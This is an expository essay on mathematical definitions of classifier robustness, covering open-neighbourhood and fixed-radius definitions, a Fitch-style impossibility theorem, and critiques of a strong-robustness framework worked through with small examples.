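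The difference comes from a convention about the threshold. If the same network answered "yes" at scores of 0.9 or more, the "yes" region would be closed and the "no" region open. "No" would then be globally robust and "yes" would not, even though only the answers at a score of exactly 0.9 would change. In the 10,000-pixel classifier, these inputs form a flat surface with zero volume.

Turnbull and Čevora require robustness for both labels together. They call a classifier strict if it outputs a discrete label rather than a probability, and stable if it is strict and every input has an open neighbourhood in which the label does not change. Each label region of a stable classifier is a union of these neighbourhoods, so it is open. They conclude that a strict classifier with two labels can be stable only on a disconnected space, though they do not mention that constant classifiers are an exception.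 They add that on a connected space some points change label under any perturbation. This claim is too strong, because only some arbitrarily small perturbations of those points have to change the label.

*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) proves the corresponding result for any finite number of labels. A classifier on the cube [−M, M]ⁿ must be constant if it is continuous as a map to a discrete set of labels. The open-neighbourhood definition can therefore be vacuous for a network when applied to "yes" alone, even though only constant classifiers meet it for all labels at all inputs of a connected space.

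Modal logic can express this result in one formula. According to Becker, Yang and Abate (2023), in *Shower of Semantics*, a set of student slides, formulas with □ and ◇ alone cannot define connectedness. Goldblatt and Hodkinson note that it becomes possible with a further operator ∀, meaning "at every point". One suitable formula is

∀(□p ∨ □¬p) → (∀p ∨ ∀¬p).

If p stands for "the answer is yes", the formula means that a classifier whose answer is robust at every input gives the same answer everywhere.

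Open regions also matter for what a program can compute. Suppose a program receives each pixel value as a series of increasingly accurate approximations and has to answer after reading finitely many. It must then give the same answer for any other input that fits those approximations. If "yes" means a score above 0.9, the program can confirm a "yes" at 0.93 by calculating the score to within 0.01. It can never confirm a "no" at exactly 0.9, because a score slightly above 0.9 always remains possible. *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (2024) concludes more generally that only constant classifiers are computable in this exact sense on a space such as the open cube (0, 1)^d. Actual programs avoid the difficulty by rounding their inputs, which makes the set of inputs discrete.

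Turnbull and Čevora accept boundary points, provided that a randomly chosen input is unlikely to be unstable. They apply this condition both to formal instability, which means that inputs with different labels exist at arbitrarily small distances, and to computational instability, which involves changes above some minimum resolution.

Under these definitions, a classifier can be both stable and formally unstable. Suppose the inputs are all the numbers from 0 to 1 except 0.5, and the classifier assigns label 0 below 0.5 and label 1 above it. Every input has a neighbourhood with a single label, so the classifier is stable. But two inputs on opposite sides of 0.5, such as 0.4999 and 0.5001, have different labels however close they are, so the classifier is also formally unstable.

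### Several classes and ties

Suppose a network with three classes gives an input the scores 3.0, 2.4 and 1.1. The top class leads by 0.6 and keeps its lead as long as the absolute changes in the three scores add up to less than 0.6. *Persistent Classification* (Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues, 2024) uses this observation to show that the score lists with a single highest score form an open set and those with a tie for highest form a closed one.

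Huang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for inputs. Let l be the winning class at an input. For every other class i, the score of l minus the score of i is continuous and positive at that input, so it stays positive within some distance η_i. Because there are finitely many classes, the smallest of these distances is positive, and l has the highest score everywhere within it.

If tied inputs get no label, every label region of a continuous network is open, so each label is globally robust, without the asymmetry between "yes" and "no". This does not contradict Turnbull and Čevora, because when at least two classes win somewhere, the space without the ties is a union of disjoint open regions and is therefore disconnected. The unlabelled ties play the same role as the abstain label of Leino and colleagues, but without a band of positive width between the regions.

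A classifier that must always return a label needs a rule for ties, and the rule determines which labels pass. One simple rule chooses the tied class listed first. The last class is then chosen only when its score is strictly the highest, so its region is open. The first class is chosen whenever its score is at least tied for the highest, so its region is closed. On a connected space, the first class's label is therefore not globally robust if it is assigned to some inputs but not all. Reversing the list would swap the verdicts for these two classes without changing the network's scores.

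### Pixels and tokens

The asymmetry also disappears when every input is an isolated point, meaning that some ball around it contains no other input. In an 8-bit image, every pixel value is a multiple of 1/255. Two different images are therefore at least 1/255 apart in l-infinity, so the open ball of radius 1/255 around an image contains only that image. This makes every set of images open.

On such a space, every behaviour of every classifier is globally robust. This includes the answer "no" at a score of exactly 0.9, the labels of a discontinuous network, and the output of a table that assigns each image a random label.

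One definition calls a classifier robust if it gives the same label to any two images less than a fixed ε apart in l-infinity distance. On 8-bit images, every classifier passes when ε is at most 1/255, because no two distinct images are that close. If ε is any larger and all 8-bit images are allowed, only constant classifiers pass, because any image can be turned into any other through steps smaller than ε.

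Language models also have discrete inputs. A prompt is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If the distance between two prompts of the same length is the number of positions at which they differ, and prompts of different lengths are at least 1 apart, then every prompt is isolated. Hornischer gives the example of a model that continues "The sun is" with "shining". This behaviour would be robust at that prompt even if changing any one word produced a different continuation. Hornischer suggests that prompts with the same meaning could count as similar, which would require a different choice of open sets.

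When every input is isolated, the logic of □ and ◇ has an extra law, ◇p → p. Becker and colleagues note that this law characterises the discrete spaces, those in which every set is open. For a classifier, it means that any behaviour found arbitrarily close to an input also occurs at the input itself. McKinsey and Tarski's theorem excludes spaces with isolated points, so it does not cover 8-bit images, and the laws of S4 are not the complete laws for them.

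Whether a network counts as robust therefore depends on which inputs are treated as possible. A stop-sign classifier is not robust for the answer "no" if pixels can take any real value and both answers occur, but it is robust if pixels can only take multiples of 1/255. Any classifier also passes if the only inputs considered are a finite set of test images, so passing is uninformative in both cases.

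### Attempts to strengthen the definition

One objection to the open-neighbourhood definition is that the radius can be too small to matter. Hornischer agrees that a radius below computer precision is useless in practice. But requiring a minimum radius at every input brings back the fixed-radius definition, under which only constant classifiers are robust. Requiring a minimum radius only for confident answers, or only at inputs that the data can produce, avoids that result but changes the definition in another way.

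A definition that allows a small chance of error is still vacuous if the amount of noise may depend on the input. Bell and colleagues point out that, for any required probability below 1, an input off the decision boundary keeps its label with at least that probability under sufficiently weak Gaussian noise. Noise that weak almost always leaves the input within the ball where the label is constant.

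Hornischer also considers requiring the region of a trustworthy behaviour to be regular open, which means equal to the interior of its closure. Some open regions fail this requirement. For example, if the inputs are the real numbers, the score is the smaller of 1 and 0.9 + |x − 1|, and the answer is "yes" when the score exceeds 0.9, then the "yes" region is every point except x = 1. This region is open but not regular open, because its closure is the whole line, and so is the interior of that closure. Raising the threshold to 0.91 widens the gap to the interval from 0.99 to 1.01 and makes the region regular open.

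The new requirement thus excludes only gaps with no interior. The 1,000 "yes" intervals in the sine example still pass, because wider "no" intervals separate them. Taking the closure adds the endpoints of each "yes" interval, and taking the interior removes them.

Regular openness changes which general principles about robustness hold. If a regular open region is not the whole space, neither is its closure, so some open set lies entirely outside the region. A behaviour that is absent somewhere is then robustly absent somewhere, unlike "yes" in the example with the single gap. However, another principle that Hornischer proposes now fails. It requires that if "yes" is trustworthy, so is the classifier's resistance to being tricked into "yes" by an arbitrarily small change. In the 10,000-pixel classifier, this resistance holds everywhere except on the boundary, and that region is open but not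 regular open.

Under another alternative, the d-semantics, [d]φ is true at an input if φ holds at every *other* point of some open set around it. The classifier with the single gap would then "robustly" answer "yes" at x = 1, where its actual answer is "no". An isolated 8-bit image has no other inputs nearby, so [d]yes and [d]no are both true there.

Under the d-semantics, a behaviour can therefore be robust at an input where it does not occur, but global robustness is no stricter. Goldblatt and Hodkinson note that □φ is equivalent to φ together with [d]φ, so the two versions of robustness agree at any input where φ occurs. The behaviours that are robust wherever they occur are again exactly those with open regions, and the stop-sign argument applies as before.

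The argument depends on the usual open sets of Rⁿ. Hornischer suggests that a coarser topology, based on human judgements of similarity, could block it. He also mentions domain theory, which allows a classifier to return a set of possible labels.

### Boundary inputs

The open-neighbourhood definition is weak, but it identifies boundary inputs exactly. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) defines the decision boundary as the union of the boundaries of all the classes. Bell and colleagues define it as the closure of the complement of the decision interior, which is the set of inputs that have some ball around them containing only one label. The two definitions agree when every input has a label, because an input is then outside the decision interior exactly when every ball around it contains another label, which places it on the boundary of its own class.

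The assigned label is robust at every input off the decision boundary and at no input on it. The definition therefore separates inputs where arbitrarily small changes can alter the label from inputs where every sufficiently small change leaves it the same. This distinction does not depend on a norm or a chosen radius, and a finite test cannot establish which kind an input is.

Hornischer uses the same idea to define when a classifier can be tricked into a behaviour. It can be tricked into "yes" at an input if it does not answer "yes" there but does at inputs arbitrarily close by. When the "yes" region is open, such inputs are exactly its boundary points. The other inputs, which Hornischer calls generic, form an open set that is also dense, meaning that every open ball contains some of them.

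Generic inputs can be rare. We can list all the fractions between 0 and 1 and surround the first with an open interval of length 0.005, the second with one half as long, and so on. These intervals cover at most 1% of the numbers from 0 to 1, although there are fractions arbitrarily close to every number. Let the score of a number be 0.9 plus its distance from the nearest number outside all the intervals. This score is continuous and exceeds 0.9 exactly inside the intervals, so the "yes" region is open and "yes" is globally robust. But at least 99% of the inputs are "no" inputs that lie on the boundary, because there are "yes" inputs arbitrarily close to them.

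Such extreme cases cannot arise in a network made of finitely many ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. The boundary of its "yes" region lies in finitely many flat pieces and has zero volume, so a randomly chosen input almost certainly has a positive radius, though that radius can be tiny. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) similarly notes that a decision region can be connected even when its boundary passes close to natural images.

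## Four principles that cannot all hold

The fixed-radius and open-neighbourhood definitions both fit a more general account of robustness. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, define robustness as the relative stability of a target when someone intervenes on a modifier. Their definition has two further parts: a domain, which is the set of interventions to consider, and a tolerance, which is the largest change in the target that still counts as stable. In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M if

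d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D.

Here D is the domain, α is the tolerance, T | do(M = m) is the target after the modifier is set to m, and d measures how much the target has changed.

Fixed-radius robustness at an input x is the case where the target is the label, the modifier is the pixel values and the domain is the norm ball around x. If d is 0 for equal labels and 1 for different ones, a tolerance of 0 means that no change within the ball alters the label. Freiesleben and Grote are mainly interested in a different target, a model's performance after release. For a model that detects Covid-19 in chest X-rays, the target could be its accuracy, the modifier the kind of images it receives, and the domain a list of X-ray machines that hospitals use.

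Freiesleben and Grote call robustness trivial when no intervention on the modifier affects the target, as with a classifier that labels every image "cat". They leave the choice of domain to the user, because it depends on which changes may occur and which worst case the user needs to rule out. The open-neighbourhood definition removes this choice by accepting any open set around the input, however small, as the domain.

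This account leaves open whether a useful classifier can be robust wherever it shows a given behaviour. Hornischer's Theorem 2 addresses this question without assuming a particular definition of robustness. It states that four principles a good definition might be expected to satisfy cannot all hold if trustworthy behaviour has a decision boundary.

### The principles

As before, □φ means that the classifier robustly shows behaviour φ. The symbol ∃ means "on some input". Hornischer assumes only classical logic and a few rules. One rule is that if a classifier robustly shows two behaviours together, it robustly shows each of them. He leaves "trustworthy" undefined because he doubts that anyone can reduce it to a precise list of conditions.

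- Factivity: □φ → φ, for every behaviour φ. If a classifier robustly labels an image "7", it labels that image "7".
- Robustness: φ → □φ, for every trustworthy φ. If the label "7" is trustworthy, the classifier assigns it robustly whenever it assigns it.
- Countermodels: ¬φ → ∃□¬φ, for every trustworthy φ. If "7" is trustworthy and the classifier does not give that label to some image, then there is an image to which it robustly does not give it.
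- Moore-closure: if φ is trustworthy, so is φ ∨ □¬φ. If "7" is trustworthy, so is the behaviour of either labelling an image "7" or robustly not doing so.

Countermodels requires only that at least one image is clearly not a 7, such as a neatly written 2 or a completely black image. Other images without the label "7" can be borderline. For example, an image on the boundary between 1 and 7 may get the label "1" and become a "7" after a slight change. Hornischer describes the principle as a minimal requirement of falsifiability.

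The sentence φ ∨ □¬φ is false when the classifier does not show φ on an input but does on a similar one. An attacker could then trick the classifier into showing φ with a small change to the input, so we call it the no-trick sentence for φ. Hornischer relates it to Moore sentences, such as "it is raining, but I do not know it". A Moore sentence can be true, but the speaker can never know that it is true, because knowing the first half would make the second half false.

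### Why the principles rule out a boundary

Theorem 2 states that if all four principles hold, every trustworthy behaviour φ satisfies ◇φ ↔ □φ on every input. Here ◇φ, short for ¬□¬φ, means that φ occurs on at least one sufficiently similar input. So if φ occurs on one similar input, it occurs on all of them. Near a decision boundary, φ occurs on some similar inputs but not others, so a trustworthy behaviour has no decision boundary.

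For the proof, let φ be a trustworthy label "7". Suppose the classifier does not label an image s "7" but labels a similar image "7", so ¬φ and ◇φ both hold at s.

1. The no-trick sentence for φ is false at s.
2. By Moore-closure, the no-trick sentence is trustworthy.
3. By Countermodels, there is an image s′ at which the no-trick sentence is robustly false.
4. The no-trick sentence is false exactly when ¬φ ∧ ◇φ is true. So □(¬φ ∧ ◇φ) holds at s′, and therefore □¬φ and □◇φ both hold there.
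5. By Factivity, □◇φ implies ◇φ, so some image similar to s′ gets the label "7".
6. But □¬φ means that no image similar to s′ gets the label "7", which is a contradiction.

So no image like s can exist, and ◇φ implies φ everywhere. By the Robustness principle, φ implies □φ, so ◇φ implies □φ. Conversely, □φ implies φ by Factivity. Factivity also means that φ implies ◇φ, because □¬φ would make φ false, so □φ implies ◇φ.

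The six steps adapt Fitch's lemma. The logician Frederic Fitch published it in 1963 and credited an anonymous referee, who much later turned out to be Alonzo Church. In its usual form, the lemma is that if every truth is knowable, every truth is already known. Suppose it is raining and nobody knows it. Then "it is raining and nobody knows it" is a truth that nobody can know, because anyone who knew it would know that it is raining, which would make the second half false. Philosophers mostly use the lemma as an objection to verificationism, the view that all truths are knowable.

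Hornischer replaces "someone knows" with "robustly" and "possibly" with "on some input". The Countermodels principle then corresponds to the verificationist's claim, although it applies only to the absence of trustworthy behaviours. The unknowable truth corresponds to ¬φ ∧ ◇φ, which can be true at an input but never robustly true.

### Which principle fails under each definition

To apply the theorem to a particular definition, Hornischer temporarily counts a behaviour as trustworthy if it is robust wherever it occurs. The Robustness principle then holds automatically, so only the other three need checking.

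With a fixed radius ε, all four principles hold. Factivity holds because every input is at distance 0 from itself. Suppose that φ is robust wherever it occurs and does not occur at s. If φ occurred at an input less than ε from s, it would be robust there and so would also occur at s. So φ occurs at no input less than ε from s, and its absence at s is robust, as Countermodels requires. It also follows that the no-trick sentence is true at every input, and a behaviour that occurs at every input is robust, so Moore-closure holds too. Theorem 2 then implies that no robust behaviour has a boundary, which agrees with the constant-only result.

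Hornischer takes the fact that the most straightforward definition satisfies all the principles as support for them. But under this definition, Countermodels and Moore-closure hold only because there are no boundaries, so the support is weak. If a definition satisfies Factivity and counts all robust behaviours as trustworthy, Countermodels and Moore-closure together are equivalent to the absence of boundaries. Theorem 2 proves one direction, and the argument in the previous paragraph gives the other.

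Under the open-neighbourhood definition, Factivity holds because the interior of a region is contained in that region. Moore-closure holds because the regions of φ and □¬φ are both open, and so is their union. Countermodels must fail because robust behaviours can have boundaries under this definition.

It fails for the no-trick sentence, which is false exactly on the boundary of φ's region. Countermodels would require an open set of inputs lying entirely within this boundary, but every open set around a boundary point also contains an input that shows φ. That input is not on the boundary, because φ's region is open and so contains none of its boundary points. In the 10,000-pixel classifier, for example, every ball around a boundary point contains images with a larger weighted sum.

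If trustworthy regions must be regular open, Countermodels holds again. But Moore-closure then fails because, as Hornischer notes, the region of a no-trick sentence may not be regular open.

| Condition on trustworthy behaviour | Factivity | Robustness | Countermodels | Moore-closure | Can it have a boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust at a fixed radius wherever it occurs | holds | holds | holds | holds | no |
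| Open region | holds | holds | fails | holds | yes |
| Regular open region | holds | holds | holds | fails | yes |

Dropping Factivity alone does not avoid the theorem, because Hornischer proves it from a weaker assumption, that □◇φ implies ◇φ and □φ implies ◇φ for every trustworthy φ. He uses this assumption to cover probabilistic robustness, under which a behaviour can be robust at an input where it does not occur. The d-semantics, which ignores the input itself, also violates Factivity, but on Rⁿ it satisfies the weaker assumption, and Countermodels fails there too.

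### Countermodels for labels and for robustness

Hornischer's examples for Countermodels concern labels, but the proof applies the principle to a sentence about robustness. Under the open-neighbourhood definition, the 10,000-pixel classifier's "yes" answer satisfies Countermodels. A uniformly grey image has w·x = 0 and is therefore about 0.022 from the boundary in l2, so the classifier robustly does not answer "yes" there. If Countermodels applied only to labels, the proof would stop at step 3, and "yes" could be trustworthy and still have a boundary.

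This restriction is reasonable because the principle, applied to the no-trick sentence, requires that if an attacker can trick the classifier at any input, then the classifier is robustly open to such tricks at some input. Nobody evaluating a classifier would ask for this. Factivity also makes such robust openness impossible, so Countermodels for the no-trick sentence requires that the classifier cannot be tricked at any input. This excludes decision boundaries, so a person who accepts boundaries has no reason to accept it. Hornischer likewise sees no reason to expect Countermodels under the open-neighbourhood definition.

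The principle is useful for labels because it excludes the classifier that answers "yes" at every number except 1. Under that classifier, no input is a clear case of "no".

Michael Dummett made a similar proposal about Fitch's lemma, claiming knowability only for statements of a certain logical form. It is difficult to decide which statements should qualify. A developer could add a monitor to a classifier that outputs "stable" wherever the no-trick sentence is true and "unstable" on the boundary. "Stable" would then be an ordinary label, and Countermodels would fail for it. A practical monitor would avoid this by outputting "unstable" on a band of positive width around the boundary, much as the classifiers of Leino and colleagues abstain there. The example still shows that the restriction has to depend on what a label means and not only on whether the classifier outputs it.

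Hornischer suggests that other replies to Fitch might also apply to robustness, and mentions one by Dorothy Edgington. Edgington replaces the claim that people can know every truth with the claim that if something is actually true, someone in a different possible situation could know that it is actually true. For classifiers, the corresponding requirement would be that if the classifier can be tricked at s, there is an input s′ at which the fact that it can be tricked *at s* is robust. But what happens at s doesn't change when s′ changes, so this fact is robust at every input. The contradiction disappears only because every classifier meets the new requirement.

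### Whether trust extends to the no-trick sentence

The no-trick sentence describes something people want to know. A safety engineer who relies on a stop-sign network has reason to ask whether a small change could make it detect a stop sign where it now detects none. Moore-closure further requires this resistance to small changes to be trustworthy whenever the label is. Hornischer argues that if someone can trick a classifier into answering "2", the classifier did not have high certainty when it withheld that answer.

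This argument gives reason to doubt the classifier's decision to withhold the label, but not necessarily the label itself. Suppose a medical test is positive only when the evidence for a disease is overwhelming, and patients just above and just below its threshold all have the disease. Those just below it get a false negative, which a tiny change would turn into a true positive. A doctor can still trust every positive result, even though such a change can produce one.

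If trustworthiness means only robustness in some open neighbourhood, Moore-closure is harmless, because it follows from unions of open sets being open. It is harder to interpret if trustworthiness also requires correct answers. Trusting the label "2" means trusting that the image shows a 2. The no-trick sentence describes the classifier, not the image, so there is no correct label to compare it with. Hornischer acknowledges that what trust means is harder to specify for complex behaviours than for labels.

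### The comparison with knowledge

Hornischer supports the Robustness principle by citing a European Commission expert group that requires trustworthy AI to be robust, and by comparing trustworthy behaviour to knowledge. Many philosophers hold that a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. In an example from Bertrand Russell, someone reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly 24 hours earlier. If they had looked a minute sooner, the same method would have given them a false belief.

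Timothy Williamson and others explain such cases with a safety condition, on which a person knows something only if they could not easily have been wrong about it. The belief must be true in all similar situations in which they hold it by the same method. Hornischer suggests that the Robustness principle is the counterpart of this condition. If a network classifies a stop sign correctly after long training, but a small perturbation would change its answer, then that answer resembles a justified true belief that falls short of knowledge.

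Williamson's argument about a person who feels cold at dawn and hot at noon uses the same idea and, like the proof of the constant-only result, proceeds in small steps. He calls a condition luminous if anyone who is in it can know that they are, and concludes that feeling cold is not luminous. Similarly, a classifier behaviour that has a boundary cannot be robust at a fixed radius at every point where it occurs.

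The comparison is imperfect, because safety and robustness require different things to stay the same. Let c mean that the image really shows a 2, and let φ mean that the classifier labels it "2". The two conditions are then

safety: φ → □(φ → c),

robustness: φ → □φ.

Safety requires the label to be correct on every similar image that gets it, while robustness requires every similar image to get the label, whether or not it is correct. A classifier that labels every image "2" is robust everywhere, but its label is unsafe near any image that does not show a 2. A classifier that always agrees with the oracle is safe everywhere, but if images of 2s can change gradually into images of 3s, its label has to change somewhere along the way, so it is not robust at any fixed radius. Theorem 2 therefore does not rule out a notion of trust that requires safety instead of the Robustness principle.

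The two arguments also justify the step from one moment to the next differently. Williamson appeals to people's limited ability to tell neighbouring states apart. A classifier that calculates with exact pixel values can respond differently to any two different images, so the argument about classifiers cannot rely on a similar limit. It bases the step directly on the Robustness principle.

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, also bases trust on safety but argues that safety does not require resistance to adversarial examples. The similar situations in the safety condition are ways the world could easily have been, and pixel distance is a poor measure of their similarity. Standing a few centimetres to one side during a chest X-ray barely changes the situation but may change the pixels greatly. If a hacker replaces a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of an infected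 patient's, the pixel distance between the copy and the original is zero, but the situations are very different.

People can be deceived too, for example by mules disguised as zebras, yet they can usually know that they are looking at a zebra. Vandenburgh concludes that what matters is whether an attack is likely where the model is used. Keeping attackers away from the inputs may then be enough, although this is difficult on social media. Safety can also fail without an attacker. If a Covid detector mistakes SARS for Covid, even its correct diagnoses are unsafe in a hospital with many SARS patients, but they may be safe elsewhere.

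Hornischer's framework can accommodate part of this objection because it does not tie similarity to pixels. A state can include the training data or the conditions of use as well as the input. But Theorem 2 holds for those kinds of similarity too, so anyone who keeps the Robustness principle must still give up one of the other three.

### A logic that permits borderline cases

Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026), in *Robust Classification in ML*, call Hornischer's article their main inspiration and do not dispute the theorem. They also interpret robustness as an interior, but their logic does not require a label to be robust wherever it occurs. For example, a developer may need robust recognition of clear stop signs but accept errors on parking signs or in extremely poor weather.

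For such cases they introduce a connective, φ ⇛ ψ, which is true if φ is robust on at least one input and ψ holds on every input where φ is robust. For example, every image that a classifier robustly labels "8" might contain two clearly defined circles, even if some borderline "8" has a gap in one of them. The ordinary implication from "8" to two circles would then be false, but the robust one would be true.

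The sentence φ ⇛ φ is true exactly when φ is robust somewhere, so we can write countermodels as ¬φ → (¬φ ⇛ ¬φ). If φ is a no-trick sentence, ¬φ ⇛ ¬φ is always false, because the failure of φ is never robust.

Pichler and Tagliaferri object that too many models qualify as robust under the usual open sets of Rⁿ, and want to derive other open sets from human judgements. The new open sets could make the definition less permissive, but they cannot restore Countermodels for every robust behaviour with a boundary. In any topology, behaviours with open regions satisfy Factivity, Robustness and Moore-closure. Countermodels holds for all of them only if every open set is also closed, as in the space of 8-bit images, where no behaviour has a boundary.

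## Open sets taken from human judgement instead of pixel distance

A continuous network passes the open-neighbourhood test for "yes" because Rⁿ has so many open sets. A coarser topology has fewer open sets, so a decision region may fail to be open even though the network's score varies continuously with the pixels. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Gao and Qi, 2016) obtains other open sets from the features an oracle uses to label inputs. Pichler and Tagliaferri build theirs from sets of images a person marks as clear cases.

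### Distances between features

Wang and colleagues split a classifier f₁ into a feature extractor g₁, which turns the input into a list of features, and a simple decision rule c₁, which turns the features into a label. In a deep network, g₁ is all the layers before the final classification layer. The oracle f₂ has the same structure, with a feature extractor g₂ and a rule c₂. To support this, they cite neuroscience research in which the visual cortex transforms an image in stages until a simple rule is enough to recognise the object.

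Each extractor comes with a distance between lists of features, d₁ for the classifier and d₂ for the oracle. These produce two distances between inputs:

D₁(x, x′) = d₁(g₁(x), g₁(x′)),

D₂(x, x′) = d₂(g₂(x), g₂(x′)).

Both are pseudometrics, because two different inputs can have the same features and be at distance zero. The 10,000-pixel classifier has a single feature, the weighted sum w·x. This sum is 0 for both an all-black image and an all-white one, so D₁ between them is 0, although no two images are farther apart in l2. Every set that is open under D₁ and contains the black image also contains the white one.

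A ball under D₁ can be very thin in pixel space. The images whose weighted sum is within 1 of a given image's sum form a slab that extends only 0.01 in l2 to either side of that image. Wang and colleagues explain adversarial examples in the same way. They picture a ball in a network's feature distance as an ellipsoid in pixel space that is very thin in some directions, and an attack succeeds by moving along one of these. A ball in the oracle's distance is an ellipsoid with no such directions.

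### Strong-robustness

In this framework, an adversarial example for x is an input x′ that the classifier labels differently from x, although the oracle gives both the same label and D₂(x, x′) is below a limit δ₂. A classifier is strong-robust for the constants δ₂ and η if

P(f₁(x) = f₁(x′) | f₂(x) = f₂(x′) and D₂(x, x′) < δ₂) > 1 − η.

The original definition also begins with "for all x, x′", but the probability for any fixed pair would be either 0 or 1, so the condition makes more sense if x and x′ are a random pair of inputs.

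Because the condition covers only pairs with the same correct label, a classifier that always agrees with the oracle is strong-robust for every choice of constants. Such a classifier can have a decision boundary even when the inputs form a connected space, so the result that only constant classifiers are robust does not hold for strong-robustness. Constant classifiers are also strong-robust, but Wang and colleagues point out that they are useless and that a classifier has to be accurate too.

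They then assume that inputs within δ₂ of each other almost always have the same correct label, and simplify the definition by dropping the condition f₂(x) = f₂(x′). This removes the advantage, because if the probability has to be 1, as in their main theorems, and inputs can occur anywhere in a connected space, the classifier must give almost every input the same label.

A high probability over random pairs does not rule out adversarial examples. Suppose the oracle's distance is l-infinity and the 10,000-pixel classifier classifies the image with margin 10. Moving every pixel up or down by 0.004 at random typically changes the weighted sum by about 0.4, so a drop of 10 practically never happens. But changing each pixel by 0.001 in the worst direction reaches the boundary. A random sample of nearby images would almost certainly miss the adversarial examples.

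### Which topology has to be finer

By the central theorem, a classifier that is continuous almost everywhere is strong-robust if and only if the topology of D₁ is finer than the topology of D₂. Continuous almost everywhere means that, apart from a set of inputs with probability zero, every input has a radius under D₁ within which the label does not change.

The paper uses the word "finer" in two opposite ways. Its appendix gives the standard definition, under which D₁ has the finer topology if every set that is open under D₂ is also open under D₁. Inputs close enough under D₁ are then also close under D₂. But the main text explains "finer" by the reverse condition:

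D₂(x, x′) < δ₂ implies D₁(x, x′) < δ₁.

If every δ₁, however small, has a δ₂ for which this kind of implication holds, then D₁ has the coarser topology in the standard sense.

A two-feature example shows which reading the theorem needs. Let inputs be points (u, v) in a plane, where the oracle uses only u and the classifier uses both. A ball under D₂ is then a vertical strip, while a ball under D₁ can be a disc. Strips are open under both distances, but discs are open only under D₁, so D₁ has the finer topology. On the standard reading, the theorem would imply that every such classifier is strong-robust. Wang and colleagues conclude the opposite in a corollary, and in its proof they call the oracle's topology the finer one. Their results are consistent only if the theorem requires the classifier's topology to be *coarser* than the oracle's.

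The theorem's proof mixes the two readings. It starts from the standard definition, under which a D₂ ball is open under D₁, and then places the D₂ ball inside a D₁ ball. But openness guarantees only that each point in the D₂ ball has a D₁ ball around it that fits inside the D₂ ball.

With the direction corrected, part of the theorem is easy to prove. Suppose every label's region is open under D₁, and D₁ has a coarser topology than D₂. Then every region is also open under D₂, so each input has some radius, measured by the oracle's distance, within which the label stays the same. This is open-neighbourhood robustness with the oracle's open sets in place of the usual ones.

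### One constant for all inputs

Strong-robustness requires more than open regions because it uses the same δ₂ for every input. Wang and colleagues introduce this extra requirement when they derive a formula from their definition of continuity almost everywhere. The definition lets the radius depend on the input, but the formula uses a single radius for all inputs.

A small example shows the effect. Let an input be a number chosen evenly between 0 and 1, which is also the only feature of both the classifier and the oracle. The oracle's label changes at 0.7 and the classifier's at 0.5. Both are continuous almost everywhere and their topologies are identical, so the theorem implies that the probability in the definition is 1. It can be calculated for δ₂ = 0.1:

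1. Pairs of inputs correspond to points in a square with area 1. The pairs that are less than 0.1 apart cover an area of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.
2. The oracle gives different labels to some of these pairs, which cover an area of 0.01. The remaining area is 0.18.
3. The classifier gives different labels to pairs covering another 0.01.
4. The probability is therefore 0.17/0.18, or about 94.4%.

The classifier is strong-robust for η = 0.1 but not for η = 0.05. This contradicts both the theorem and the paper's claim that the probability is always 0 or 1 for classifiers that are continuous almost everywhere.

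Wang and colleagues discuss pairs of inputs on opposite sides of the classifier's boundary but assign them a probability of zero. Only the boundary itself, the number 0.5, has probability zero. The inputs less than 0.1 from it make up a fifth of all inputs, and each has an adversarial example.

### One unnecessary feature

Two corridors of argument lead from the theorem to practical advice, one about which features a classifier uses and one about how it measures distance. On features, Wang and colleagues distinguish four cases, assuming that both distances come from norms:

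| Features the classifier uses | Strong-robust? | Can it be accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the oracle's | yes | yes |
| All of the oracle's and some others | no | yes |
| Only some of the oracle's | yes | no |
| Some of the oracle's missing, some others added | no | no |

Wang and colleagues call a feature unnecessary if the oracle does not use it. A spam filter that counts words in a font too small to read uses an unnecessary feature, and a spammer can change its output without changing what people see. In the detection of malicious PDF files, the oracle is a program that opens each file on an isolated virtual machine and records what the file does. Two classifiers relied partly on superficial features, such as whether the file had a long comment section, and an automated search always found harmful files that they accepted. Wang and colleagues also suggest that different networks learn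 some of the same unnecessary features, which would explain why an adversarial example for one network often fools another.

These examples are convincing because the unnecessary features have a large influence on the answer. The corollary applies however small that influence is. Let u and v both lie between 0 and 1. The oracle answers "yes" if u > 0.5, and the classifier answers "yes" if

u + v/1,000,000 > 0.5.

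They can disagree only when u is between 0.499999 and 0.5. With δ₂ = 0.1, the classifier gives different labels to fewer than one in a million of the pairs that the definition covers, so it is strong-robust for any η of at least 0.000001. This contradicts the corollary, which implies that the classifier is not strong-robust.

The range of the feature v also matters. If v could be any real number, an attacker could get either answer for any input by making v large enough, positive or negative, and the oracle's distance between the original and altered inputs would still be zero. Every input would then have an adversarial example that exploits v, whereas almost none does when v has a limited range, even with the same weight on v.

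The corollary even fails for a classifier that extracts v but does not use it. This classifier outputs "yes" exactly when u > 0.5, so it agrees with the oracle on every input and is strong-robust by definition. The corollary implies that it is not strong-robust, because v is one of its features. The error is in the theorem's proof, which assumes that two inputs get different labels whenever their features are far enough apart, but two photographs of dogs can have very different features and both get the label "dog".

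This case also shows that the split into features and decision rule is partly arbitrary. If we described the same classifier as extracting only u, the theorem would lead to the opposite conclusion. Strong-robustness depends only on the labels and the oracle, so a correct criterion for it cannot depend on how we divide the classifier.

### The same features with any norm

Wang and colleagues prove in a second corollary that a classifier is strong-robust if it uses the same features as the oracle and both measure distance with norms, even different ones. They summarise this as "norm doesn't matter". Their proof uses the fact that all norms on Rⁿ have the same open sets. They also conclude that the decision rule c₁ does not affect strong-robustness.

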